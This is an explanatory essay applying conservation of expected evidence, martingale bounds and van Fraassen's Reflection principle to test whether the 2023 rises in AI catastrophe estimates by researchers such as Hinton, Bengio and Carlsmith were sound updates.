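# Conservation of expected evidence as a test of the 2023 rise in AI catastrophe estimates

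## The 2023 rise in AI catastrophe estimates and the question it leaves

A catastrophe estimate, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then GPT-4, a more capable model, several prominent AI researchers said they had become much more worried, and some gave numerical estimates. Two of these researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for work on the neural networks that the new systems build on.

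Their change of mind raises a question about rational belief more than about computer science. A person who weighs evidence correctly should not expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If the 2023 estimates later fell back or kept climbing, that might indicate how well the people who gave them had handled the evidence.

### What a catastrophe estimate measures

Two people who both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% may mean different things. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Bengio used a still broader definition in his essay *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), counting severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the death of a large fraction of humanity.

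Estimates also differ in their time limits. Some cover the next decade, some run to 2100, and many have no stated limit. Some estimates are also conditional. If someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI surpasses humans this century, and a 50% chance that it does, their unconditional estimate is about 10%, and a journalist could fairly report either 20% or 10%. People also make different assumptions about policy. Bengio's June essay sets out a calculation for a world without relevant new regulation, whereas other people build the expected human response into their figure.

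Small changes of wording can shift the answers even among similar respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Among those told to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share giving at least a 10% chance was 47% when the question asked about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It was 51% when the question covered only cases caused by a human failure to control advanced AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable. Different respondents answered these last two versions, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Still, a difference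 of a few points between two such figures may reflect only how the question was worded.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users within two months, Mannie (2023) reported for Global News. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and an open letter that month called for a pause in training more powerful systems. By July, the letter had about 33,000 signatories, including Bengio, according to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023).

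At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether such systems would become more intelligent than people. *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, in Popular Science, reports that he had believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He explained the change by comparing computers with brains. According to MIT Sloan's report of a talk he gave that week, he had long thought computer models were the weaker of the two, and now regarded AI as a relatively imminent "existential threat". He had changed his view of when machines will overtake people and of what kind of thing the machines are, and a listener can infer from this that his estimate of the danger went up, but none of these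 remarks includes a probability of catastrophe.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter warning. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

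The fullest account of a change of mind is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay by Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. He recalled that he first searched ChatGPT for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, which he called "completely unexpected". GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought furthest off. He had once expected human-level AI to be decades to centuries away, but was now 90% confident it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

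In July he gave ABC News a number: "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs were a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a greater than 50% chance that AI or its users would turn it against humanity at scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. They fit the scheme in his June essay, which multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P_A \times \big(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\big) \times (1-P_D)$$

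Here $P_A$ is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. $P_B$ is the chance that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and $P_C$ is the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. The large bracket is the chance that at least one of these two events happens, assuming they are independent. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences hold. If the first and last terms are both 50%, the bracket must be about 80% to produce Bengio's 20%.

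The product in this scheme depends heavily on the timeline. If $P_A$ is 5% instead of 50% and everything else stays the same, the product drops from 20% to 2%. The 5% is only an illustration, since Bengio's August essay describes his earlier view in words and gives no earlier catastrophe figure. But it shows that someone's ten-year catastrophe estimate could rise tenfold just because they came to expect advanced AI sooner, without any change in their opinion of how dangerous it would be once it exists.

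### How good the record of the rise is

The evidence for the 2023 rise is mainly public statements by individuals, which are awkward to use. The Center for AI Safety's sentence contains no probability, so people with estimates as different as 0.1% and 50% could sign it. Bengio told ABC News that even a 0.1% chance of doom would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it.

The evidence for people's earlier estimates is weaker than the evidence for their later ones, because most people described their former views only after abandoning them and may have misremembered them. In June, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of the time until superhuman AI, which had been "20 to 100 years". In August, he described his old estimate for human-level AI as "decades to centuries". The difference is small, but the two descriptions would give different answers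 for the size of his revision.

Not everyone raised their estimate in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". Reporters had much more reason to write about famous scientists who had changed their minds than about those who had not. The surveys of Grace and colleagues found the same median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The documented rise is therefore in what some well-known people said publicly, and it doesn't show a shift across the whole profession.

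Hinton and Bengio revised their views in response to the same few products in the same few months, so their revisions are not independent assessments of the danger. Bengio told TIME in 2023 that the two men had arrived at much the same view "without talking to each other", which rules out one copying the other. But if the products were misleading, they could have misled both men in the same way.

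### Credence, evidence and an everyday case

Philosophers use *credence* for the probability a person actually gives to a claim, which can differ from the number they state in public because of caution, rhetoric or vagueness. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". But the theory of rational belief is about how credences ought to respond to evidence.

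A homeowner thinks there is a 30% chance that her roof leaks. This is her *prior*, her credence before the next piece of evidence. After a wet night, she finds a damp patch on the ceiling. A wet night produces a patch 80% of the time if the roof leaks, and condensation produces one 20% of the time if the roof is sound. Out of 100 houses like hers, 30 have leaks and 24 of those show a patch, while 70 have sound roofs and 14 of those show one. So 24 of the 38 houses with patches have leaks, and her credence should rise to 63%. This is her *posterior*, her credence after the evidence, and it becomes her prior for whatever she learns next.

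### Three accounts of the rise

One account of 2023 is that people overreacted, raising their estimates further than the evidence warranted because the product was so vivid. ChatGPT answered in fluent sentences, which made it easy to imagine a person at the other end. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that much of the anxiety comes from confusing humans with machines. He argued that evolution gave people desires, while a language model waiting for the next prompt has none. TIME described Bengio's first response to ChatGPT as "visceral". The word "overreaction" was also used in a different sense at the time. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, a set of comments from academics at the Australian university in June 2023, the researcher Fan Yang objected that technological risks fall mostly on people who are already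 disadvantaged. That objection is about which risks get attention, and it leaves open how far GPT-4 should have moved anyone's credence.

On the second account, the estimates had been too low for years, and 2023 was a *late correction*. The best evidence for this is Bengio's account of his own behavior. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about the difficulty of keeping control of superhuman machines, before it came out. He followed the argument but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". He also thought it likely that nothing fundamental had changed in the design of the new models apart from more computing power and longer training or better data. If so, someone who had taken the earlier models seriously and projected their growth forward might have worried sooner. Hinton recommended this exercise in 2023, saying of recent progress, "Take the difference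 and propagate it forwards," in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*. He could have done the same in 2021, though with less evidence.

The remaining possibility is that people raised their estimates because they learned something new. Perhaps a reasonable observer in 2022 would have thought it unlikely that a system trained largely to predict text would master language as soon as it did. Bengio also mentions the discovery that people could turn a dialogue system into an agent acting on the internet at almost no cost, as the program AutoGPT had illustrated. If developments like these were surprising and relevant to the danger, a large revision was the correct response, and nobody had been negligent before.

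These accounts can all be partly true of one person, and introspection will not show how much each one explains. In one essay, Bengio reports a gut reaction, years of avoiding the subject and a real surprise, and adds that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking.

The size of the jump doesn't show whether it was justified either. The homeowner went from 30% to 63%, and given her evidence she was right to. In winter, if condensation caused patches in 60% of houses with sound roofs, the same patch would justify a move only to about 36%, and going to 63% would be an overreaction. In a third case, she has left a surveyor's letter about slipped tiles unread since spring, and it should have put her at 60% all along. If patches are so common this season that 70% of houses with sound roofs have one, the patch justifies only the step from 60% to 63%, and the rest of her jump comes from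 taking the letter into account months late. An onlooker who saw only the two numbers could not tell these cases apart. He would also need to know how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis and what she should have believed beforehand, and both are in dispute for AI catastrophe.

Forecasters usually settle disagreements by waiting for the outcome and scoring the predictions. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast, and a long-range forecast that hasn't come true yet may still do so.

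The remaining evidence is the estimates people gave after the jump. Someone who overreacted should tend to drift back as the vividness fades and ordinary evidence accumulates. Someone who was correcting late and stopped halfway should keep raising their estimate. Someone who learned the right amount might move either way, but an onlooker could not have predicted which. The same is true of someone who had finished a late correction, so later estimates can't separate these last two cases. Estimates are also comparable only if the same person gives them for the same event, with the same time limit and conditions. What would a fall, stability or a further rise after 2023 show about the original jump, and have enough people repeated their estimates to establish which occurred?

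## What conservation of expected evidence requires

The homeowner might have found her ceiling dry. Of the 100 houses like hers, 62 show no patch after a wet night, and 6 of those 62 have leaking roofs. A dry ceiling would therefore have lowered her credence in a leak from 30% to about 10%, whereas the patch raised it to 63%. Before she looked, she had a 38% chance of finding a patch and a 62% chance of finding the ceiling dry. Weighted by those chances, the two possible credences average 30%, which is the credence she started with.

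The average can't come out any other way, because looking at the ceiling sorts the 30 leaking houses into 24 with a patch and 6 without but doesn't change how many houses leak.

### The theorem and its name

Write $H$ for a hypothesis, $E$ for an observation that may or may not occur, and $P(H \mid E)$ for the probability of $H$ given $E$. Then

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E)$$

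$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The first line holds because $H$, if true, is true either together with $E$ or without it. The second uses the definition of conditional probability, $P(H \mid E) = P(H \text{ and } E)/P(E)$, once for each term. Subtracting $P(H)$ from both sides gives a statement about changes:

$$0 = P(E)\,\big[P(H \mid E) - P(H)\big] + P(\text{not } E)\,\big[P(H \mid \text{not } E) - P(H)\big]$$

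The homeowner's estimate had a 38% chance of rising by 33 percentage points and a 62% chance of falling by 20. The expected rise and the expected fall are each about 12.6 points, so they cancel.

Mathematicians had long known this result as a case of the law of total expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave it its present name in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His opening example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers took both fear and calm as proof of a woman's guilt. But if fear makes guilt more probable, calm has to make it less probable. Likewise, someone who would treat an impressive new AI model as evidence of coming catastrophe has to treat a disappointing one as evidence against it. And if they were nearly sure the model would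 impress them, seeing it do so should barely change their estimate.

### From one observation to a sequence of estimates

People revise an estimate many times. Let $p_t$ be a person's credence in $H$ at time $t$, given everything they know by then. The theorem applies at each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at } t\,\big] = p_t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen next, weighted by the person's own probabilities. A sequence is a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. Its expected value at any later date then equals its present value too. If the homeowner finds a patch and calls a roofer, her possible credences after his visit average 63%. If she finds no patch and still calls him, they average about 10%. The evening before, her expected credence after the roofer's visit, averaged over both cases, is 30%.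 Once someone opens the roof and settles the matter, her credence will be either 0% or 100%, so a 30% credence now amounts to a 30% chance of ending at 100%.

The martingale property does not limit how often an estimate may change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa argues that a rational estimate can move by a percentage point in most weeks, although he advises against deliberately trying to update that often.

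The derivation contains a gap that matters for real people. It concerns the conditional probabilities a person holds today, and someone may not follow them when the evidence arrives. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about the credences people will actually have, which he called *Reflection*:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r\big) = r$$

In words, your present probability for $A$, on the supposition that you will later give it a probability of $r$, should be $r$. If you don't know what your later credence will be, your present one should equal the average of the possibilities. Van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) defends a looser version, which requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you might come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain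 on the evening news, although under the forecaster's own procedures every possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning. Something is wrong with the evening forecast whether or not it rains.

*Conditionalization* is the policy of always updating to the probability one previously held conditional on the new evidence. A person who follows this policy and expects to keep following it will satisfy Reflection. In the other direction, *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) showed that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. An onlooker could therefore check whether a researcher's 2023 revision made sense as learning from evidence if they could see every posterior the researcher might have reached, but they see only the one the researcher did reach.

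### The direction of a change can be predictable

The theorem allows a rational person to predict which way their estimate will probably move, as long as the expected change is zero. The first error listed in Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) is the common belief that the theorem rules out such predictions. Demski gives the example of someone who is already fairly sure of a universal law. Each time they look and find no counterexample, their confidence should rise slightly, and they expect this to keep happening. A single counterexample would reduce their confidence to zero, and this large but unlikely loss balances the small gains they expect.

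The same misreading leads people to expect good forecasts to move up and down like a symmetric random walk. According to *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023), good forecasting platforms commonly show steady runs in one direction, which are compatible with rational forecasting when the possible future credences are skewed. Accounting for future evidence in advance requires only that today's credence equal the expected future one.

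The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to AI in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6, at that time a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability of doom today should be

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 42\%$$

If your estimate is 42%, you can be 80% confident that new evidence will raise it by 8 points and still have no reason to change it now. The 20% chance of a 32-point fall balances the likely rise, because each change multiplied by its probability comes to 6.4 points. Raising your estimate to 50% in anticipation of the likely evidence would therefore be a mistake.

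Carlsmith then changed the example to show what he thinks often goes wrong. Today, while GPT-6 is still a comfortable distance away, you say that doom would be 20% likely if it were scary smart and 10% likely otherwise, which makes 18% overall. Then GPT-6 arrives, as capable as you expected, and seeing it frightens you into saying 50%. If that later reaction is sound, your overall estimate today should have been 42%. The mismatch could also cost you money, setting aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about doom. Suppose a ticket pays \$100 in the event of doom. Today you would agree to sell it for \$30 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, because you would expect to value it at \$20 by then. When the time came, you would value it at \$50 but still have to sell it for \$30.

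In most situations, your credence is more likely to move towards what you already think is true than away from it. The homeowner thought her roof was probably sound, and her credence in a leak had a 62% chance of falling. Carlsmith concludes that people who think AI doom unlikely should usually expect to feel safer as evidence comes in, and should be suspicious if they keep getting more worried. He allows for exceptions, such as a traveller whose risk of a car accident rises as the trip becomes less likely to be cancelled.

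The theorem's average is taken over possible futures, only one of which happens. If a thousand researchers all held the 42% view and GPT-6 turned out scary smart, all thousand would move to 50%. Their average change would be a rise of 8 points, though none of them had made a mistake. The 2023 revisions also had shared causes, so the many rises that year are much weaker evidence of bad updating than the same number of independent rises would be.

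### How far a credence may be expected to climb

Even if someone can predict that her estimate will probably rise, conservation of expected evidence limits the chance she can give to a large rise. Suppose she puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, and let $q$ be the chance she gives to ever reaching 20%. In the futures where she reaches it, she will then consider catastrophe at least 20% likely, so those futures alone contribute at least $q \times 20\%$ to her present credence. That credence is only 5%, so $q$ can be at most 25%. In general, nobody should give more than a $1/k$ chance to their credence ever reaching $k$ times its present value.

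To prove this, follow her credence from its present value $p_0$ and stop at the first moment it reaches $kp_0$, or at some final date $N$ if it hasn't got there. A rule for stopping that uses only what she knows at the time can't change a martingale's average. (This is the optional stopping theorem.) So the credence at the stopping moment, $p_{\text{stop}}$, still averages $p_0$, and

$$p_0 = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{stop}}\,] \;\ge\; k p_0 \times P(\text{reaches } kp_0 \text{ by } N)$$

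Dividing by $kp_0$ shows that the chance of reaching $kp_0$ by any date $N$ is at most $1/k$, so the chance of ever reaching it is also at most $1/k$. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on analysing rare events, uses the same stopping argument to prove the general result. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) credits that result to Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) gives a conditional version that applies from any later time, so once the person in the example has reached 20%, she should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 40%.

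So she should have thought a rise from 5% to 20% no more than 25% likely. Events with a one-in-four chance happen often, so one such rise is weak evidence that anything went wrong. The limit is much tighter for very small estimates. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had offered a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, while doubting that such estimates make much sense. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a one-in-10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%, and at most a one-in-50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%.

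There is a matching limit on the evidence that causes a jump. Since $P(H \text{ and } E)$ can't exceed $P(H)$,

$$P(H \mid E) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

An event that you thought 50% likely can at most double your credence in anything. Quadrupling it takes an event that you thought at most 25% likely. A researcher who says that GPT-4 was about as good as expected, and also that it raised their estimate from 5% to 20%, is being inconsistent, unless something else happened in the meantime or the 5% was wrong to begin with. ChatGPT did surprise Bengio. If his earlier ten-year estimate had been 2%, as in the illustration above, reaching 20% would require evidence that he had thought at most 10% likely.

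The limit also applies to people who are almost certain of doom, since the probability of survival is a martingale too. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance. Dropping to 99% would multiply that chance by 100, so they should be at least 99% sure that their estimate will never fall that far. For moderate estimates, the limit is much looser for falls than for rises. A person at 20% gives "no catastrophe" an 80% chance, and falling to 5% would raise that to 95%, so the probability that they ever get there is at most 80/95, or about 84%. A coherent person at 20% can therefore be fairly confident of one day returning to 5%, whereas one at 5% can't be confident of rising to 20%.

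Repeated swings in an estimate are harder to justify. An estimate of 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of ever rising to 30%, and an estimate of 30% should have at most a seven-eighths chance of ever falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is less than half of one percent.

### Coherence is not calibration

All these averages use the forecaster's own probabilities. The homeowner expected to find a patch 38% of the time, and her possible posteriors average 30% only if patches appear that often. If the 30% or the 20% in her calculation was wrong, an outsider who watched her inspect many such houses would see her credence rise or fall on average, even though she applied the rule correctly every time.

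| What is actually true of the houses | How often she finds a patch | Her average credence after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Her assumptions are right | 38% | 30% |
| 60% of the roofs leak, not 30% | 56% | 40% |
| Condensation marks 60% of sound roofs, not 20% | 66% | 45% |

In the second row she started too low, and the evidence is moving her estimate closer to the right one. In the third she started at the right estimate but is reading too much into patches. The outsider sees an upward drift in both. Average drift therefore tests both a person's prior and their handling of the evidence, and a failure doesn't show which was at fault. Passing doesn't show much skill either, since a homeowner who never looked up and stayed at 30% would have no drift.

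A person's probabilities are *coherent* if they are consistent with each other, and *calibrated* if they match how often things happen, so that events given 30% occur about 30% of the time. The theorem follows from coherence alone, but an outsider can expect zero average drift only if the forecaster's probabilities for the evidence were also accurate. The same distinction arises in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) uses a martingale argument to limit how often such a test will wrongly conclude that there is no difference. The limit holds on average over the differences that the analyst thought possible, but the error rate can be higher for a particular true difference, especially a small one.

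*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk 2024) gives a stronger result. For any sequence of forecasts, however erratic, and any sequence of outcomes, there is some coherent set of initial beliefs under which the forecasts were correct responses to information that could have arrived, provided no forecast rules anything out completely. Someone who says 1% on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 2% on Wednesday may have responded correctly to extraordinary evidence twice. Stated estimates alone therefore can never prove a person incoherent. Vovk instead proposes testing whether the forecasts agree with reality. In this test, an imaginary sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against each forecast at the forecaster's own prices, without ever going into debt. If the sceptic becomes rich, either the forecasts were bad or something very improbable happened. Statistical tests of drift and excessive movement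 lead to the same kind of conclusion.

If researchers' estimates kept climbing after 2023, it could be because their 2022 estimates were too low, because they handled later evidence poorly, or because events occurred that a sensible person would not have expected.

### When your later opinion is a bad guide

Reflection requires people to treat their future selves as experts, and sometimes they have good reason not to. Michael Rescorla observes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that most philosophers find the unrestricted principle implausible. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the standard counterexamples. In one, you know that you will shortly take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti, and you know that in a year you will have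 forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection would require you to lower your credence that you are having spaghetti tonight to 10%, which you should not do while you can see it on your plate.

In each case you expect to stop responding properly to true evidence. Briggs proved that Reflection does hold for people who are certain that they will conditionalize and that what they learn will be true, given some idealizing assumptions such as perfect knowledge of their own credences. Everyone else needs a correction:

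$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r\big) = r - D_r$$

The term $D_r$ is the amount by which you expect a later credence of $r$ to exceed what your evidence will then support. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and that otherwise he will guess. You also know he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. Your credence in heads will then be 100% when it should be 95%, so $D_r$ is 5 points, and you should discount that later credence by 5 points now.

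Reflection needs a correction only if a person expects to misjudge future evidence more in one direction than the other. Someone who thinks they are as likely to overrate that evidence as to underrate it, and by as much, has an expected error of zero and can follow Reflection as it stands. Even with the correction, people must still account for good evidence that they expect but would rather not hear. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small university who believes she has made a great discovery, and who knows that most such scientists rightly come to doubt theirs within three months. If she expects those doubts to rest on sound evidence, she should be less confident today.

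Van Fraassen resisted most of the counterexamples. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and who is about to suffer from that deficiency for five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist, now warned, should promise to change his mind only for good reasons. If the deficiency is so strong that he can't keep the promise, what he says in five years won't count as his considered opinion, and Reflection won't apply to it. This reply works better as advice than as a description of people. Someone who reads a researcher's interviews from 2022 and 2023 can't tell which statements were considered opinions.

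Reflection is also hard to apply to hypotheses nobody has thought of yet. Conditionalization requires an earlier probability for the new evidence and for the hypothesis given that evidence, and a person has neither for an idea that has never occurred to them. Vovk cites the philosopher David Lewis's remark that people should sometimes revise their beliefs in response to conceptual discoveries. He also cites Ian Hacking's point that thinking takes effort, so people may change their estimates just by working through what they already knew. Hinton's reversal on how computers compare with brains seems partly a conceptual discovery, a new way of seeing familiar machines. Bengio's change of mind is less likely to be one, because he already knew the main argument for the danger.

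Carlsmith accepts that a person's later self is not always the better judge. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they board the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate to match while still on the ground. In Briggs's formula, almost all of the fear on board belongs in $D_r$. On the overreaction account of the 2023 rise, talking with ChatGPT was something like boarding the plane.

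For AI, though, Carlsmith usually sides with the later self, partly because it has more data and partly because some facts are hard to take in from far away. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is. He suspects that people can likewise argue about "superintelligence" for years without reacting to what the word means. If he is right, the calm estimates from before 2023 were the distorted ones, as the late-correction account holds. He thinks he should also defer to his future self if it meets a very capable AI and finds it less frightening than he had feared. He says that siding with the later self is a judgment call, and probability theory doesn't settle whether people see a danger better from close up.

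Carlsmith also warns against using the theorem to defend an old estimate. Someone who once put the risk at 0.00002% might see worrying demonstrations and now find 20% reasonable. The old estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of a rise that large, so they may be tempted to give a lower number to look consistent. But the old estimate may have been far too low, and it probably never came with worked-out expectations about future evidence. Carlsmith, who has revised an estimate of his own in this way, thinks it is better to admit the mistake and give the number that now seems right.

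## When a risk estimate can drift in a predictable direction without error

Carlsmith says that people who doubt AI doom should usually expect to feel safer, but there are exceptions. He credits the two clearest to Katja Grace, first author of the surveys of AI researchers. In both, a person can expect to grow more worried about something they expect not to happen.

In the first case, you are in a boat going down a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your present chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. There is a 20% chance that you will see one, and your estimate will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 8%, as they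 should. But your estimate will most likely, with a probability of 72%, rise from 8% to 10% and then fall to zero when the waterfall proves small.

The other case is a car trip planned for 3 pm. It has a 10% chance of being cancelled, and the drive carries a one-in-1,000 risk of an accident. In the morning, your risk for the day is 0.09%, and it rises to 0.1% by the time you leave. It then falls during the drive because less of the road remains.

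These patterns depend on when the evidence comes. If you could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, hearing nothing at that distance would reassure you even without a sign. Carlsmith thinks some of the danger from AI may give no advance warning, but he doubts that this is true of all of it. He adds that someone who predicts that everything will look fine until the end can't also treat early trouble as confirmation.

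### How much news about timelines can raise an estimate

Suppose you think advanced AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century and would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if it did. Your estimate of the risk of catastrophe this century is then 6%. It would rise to 10% if you learned that advanced AI will arrive, and fall to zero if you learned that it won't. Since you think arrival is more likely than not, you should expect that your estimate will probably rise for a while, even though you also think things will probably turn out well.

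An AI catastrophe before a given date requires advanced AI to arrive before then, so the earlier limit on how far one event can raise a credence applies to arrival. Shorter timelines alone can therefore multiply a person's estimate by at most one over their initial probability of arrival by that date. Any larger increase has to come from a changed opinion of how dangerous the technology would be.

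The cap is high for near dates and low for distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential risk tournament (XPT) included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave about a 1% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, by 2030. Less than three months later, Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 31% chance by the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert now gives an 80% chance of AGI this century. The definitions of AGI differ, but the table shows roughly how much a person holding each view could attribute to timelines.

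| Forecasters | Chance of AGI | Largest multiple from news that it will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | about 1% by 2030 | 100 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | about 21% by 2050 | almost 5 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% by 2030 | about 3 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100 | 1.25 |

Shorter timelines alone could thus explain a large jump in a ten-year estimate in 2023, as in the earlier illustration where Bengio's figure rose tenfold, but they usually couldn't explain a large jump in an estimate for the century. For timelines alone to raise someone's estimate from 5% to 20%, that person must have thought advanced AI had at most a 25% chance of arriving this century. Hinton had expected AI smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more. If that meant a 75% chance by 2100, news about timing could have raised his estimate for the century by only a third.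 Any larger rise would have had to come partly from his new view of how computers compare with brains.

Bengio has recalled his old timeline in two ways, and the effect of faster progress on his hundred-year estimate depends on which is right. If he expected superhuman AI in "20 to 100 years", he was already nearly sure it would arrive within a century, so faster progress could hardly have changed his estimate. If "decades to centuries" is more accurate, he may have given it only a 50% chance of arriving within a century, and faster progress could have doubled his estimate.

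Carlsmith's own revision is easier to check, because he had published the probabilities behind his estimate. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers, also lists his figures. He had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would become feasible by then at 65%. Learning that it was certain to become feasible could have raised his risk estimate to 7.7%, but he more than doubled the estimate soon after publishing it in 2021. He explains that his figures implied he would be about 92% confident of safety when facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, and he realised he would be more frightened than that. So at least part of his revision came from a higher estimate of how dangerous such AI would be.

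The cap is more complicated for people who think early arrival is especially dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose you give advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2040, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 60% chance of arriving later in the century, with a 5% risk. Your total risk is 7%. Learning only that it will arrive this century raises your estimate to 8.75%, but learning that it will arrive before 2040 raises it to 20%. The second piece of news could have multiplied your estimate by up to five, because you had thought it only 20% likely. Someone who explains a large 2023 jump this way is also saying that they had thought early arrival improbable.

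### Fixed and moving time limits

An estimate with a fixed end date should fall slightly with each year that passes safely, if nothing else changes. Suppose that in 2023 you gave a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly in the sense that each surviving year carries the same risk. With 77 years to go, your chance of no catastrophe was 90%. Three safe years later there are 74 years to go, and your estimate should be

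$$1 - 0.9^{74/77} \approx 9.6\%$$

Nobody states estimates of catastrophe precisely enough to show the small drop that the passage of time justifies, so a person who said 10% in 2023 and still says 10% for the same end date has not made an error. Someone who now says 5% needs a better reason than the passage of time.

Estimates for short windows fall much faster. At constant risk, a 20% estimate for the ten years from 2023 would fall to about 14.5% after three safe years. But hardly anyone thinks the danger from AI is constant. Three safe years should not have reassured someone who believed the danger would start only when machines surpass people, and that this was at least five years away. The size of the expected fall depends on how much danger a person had assigned to the years that have now passed, and published estimates almost never include that.

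Many people instead estimate the risk over "the next thirty years", a window that moves forward with time. If the risk per year is constant, such an estimate stays the same as long as no catastrophe occurs. If the risk per year is expected to grow, the estimate can rise without any news. Suppose you see no danger before 2050 and a risk of half a percent a year from 2050 on. At the start of 2023, the next thirty years contained three dangerous years, for a total risk of about 1.5%. At the start of 2026 they contain six, so your estimate has doubled although you haven't changed your mind about anything.

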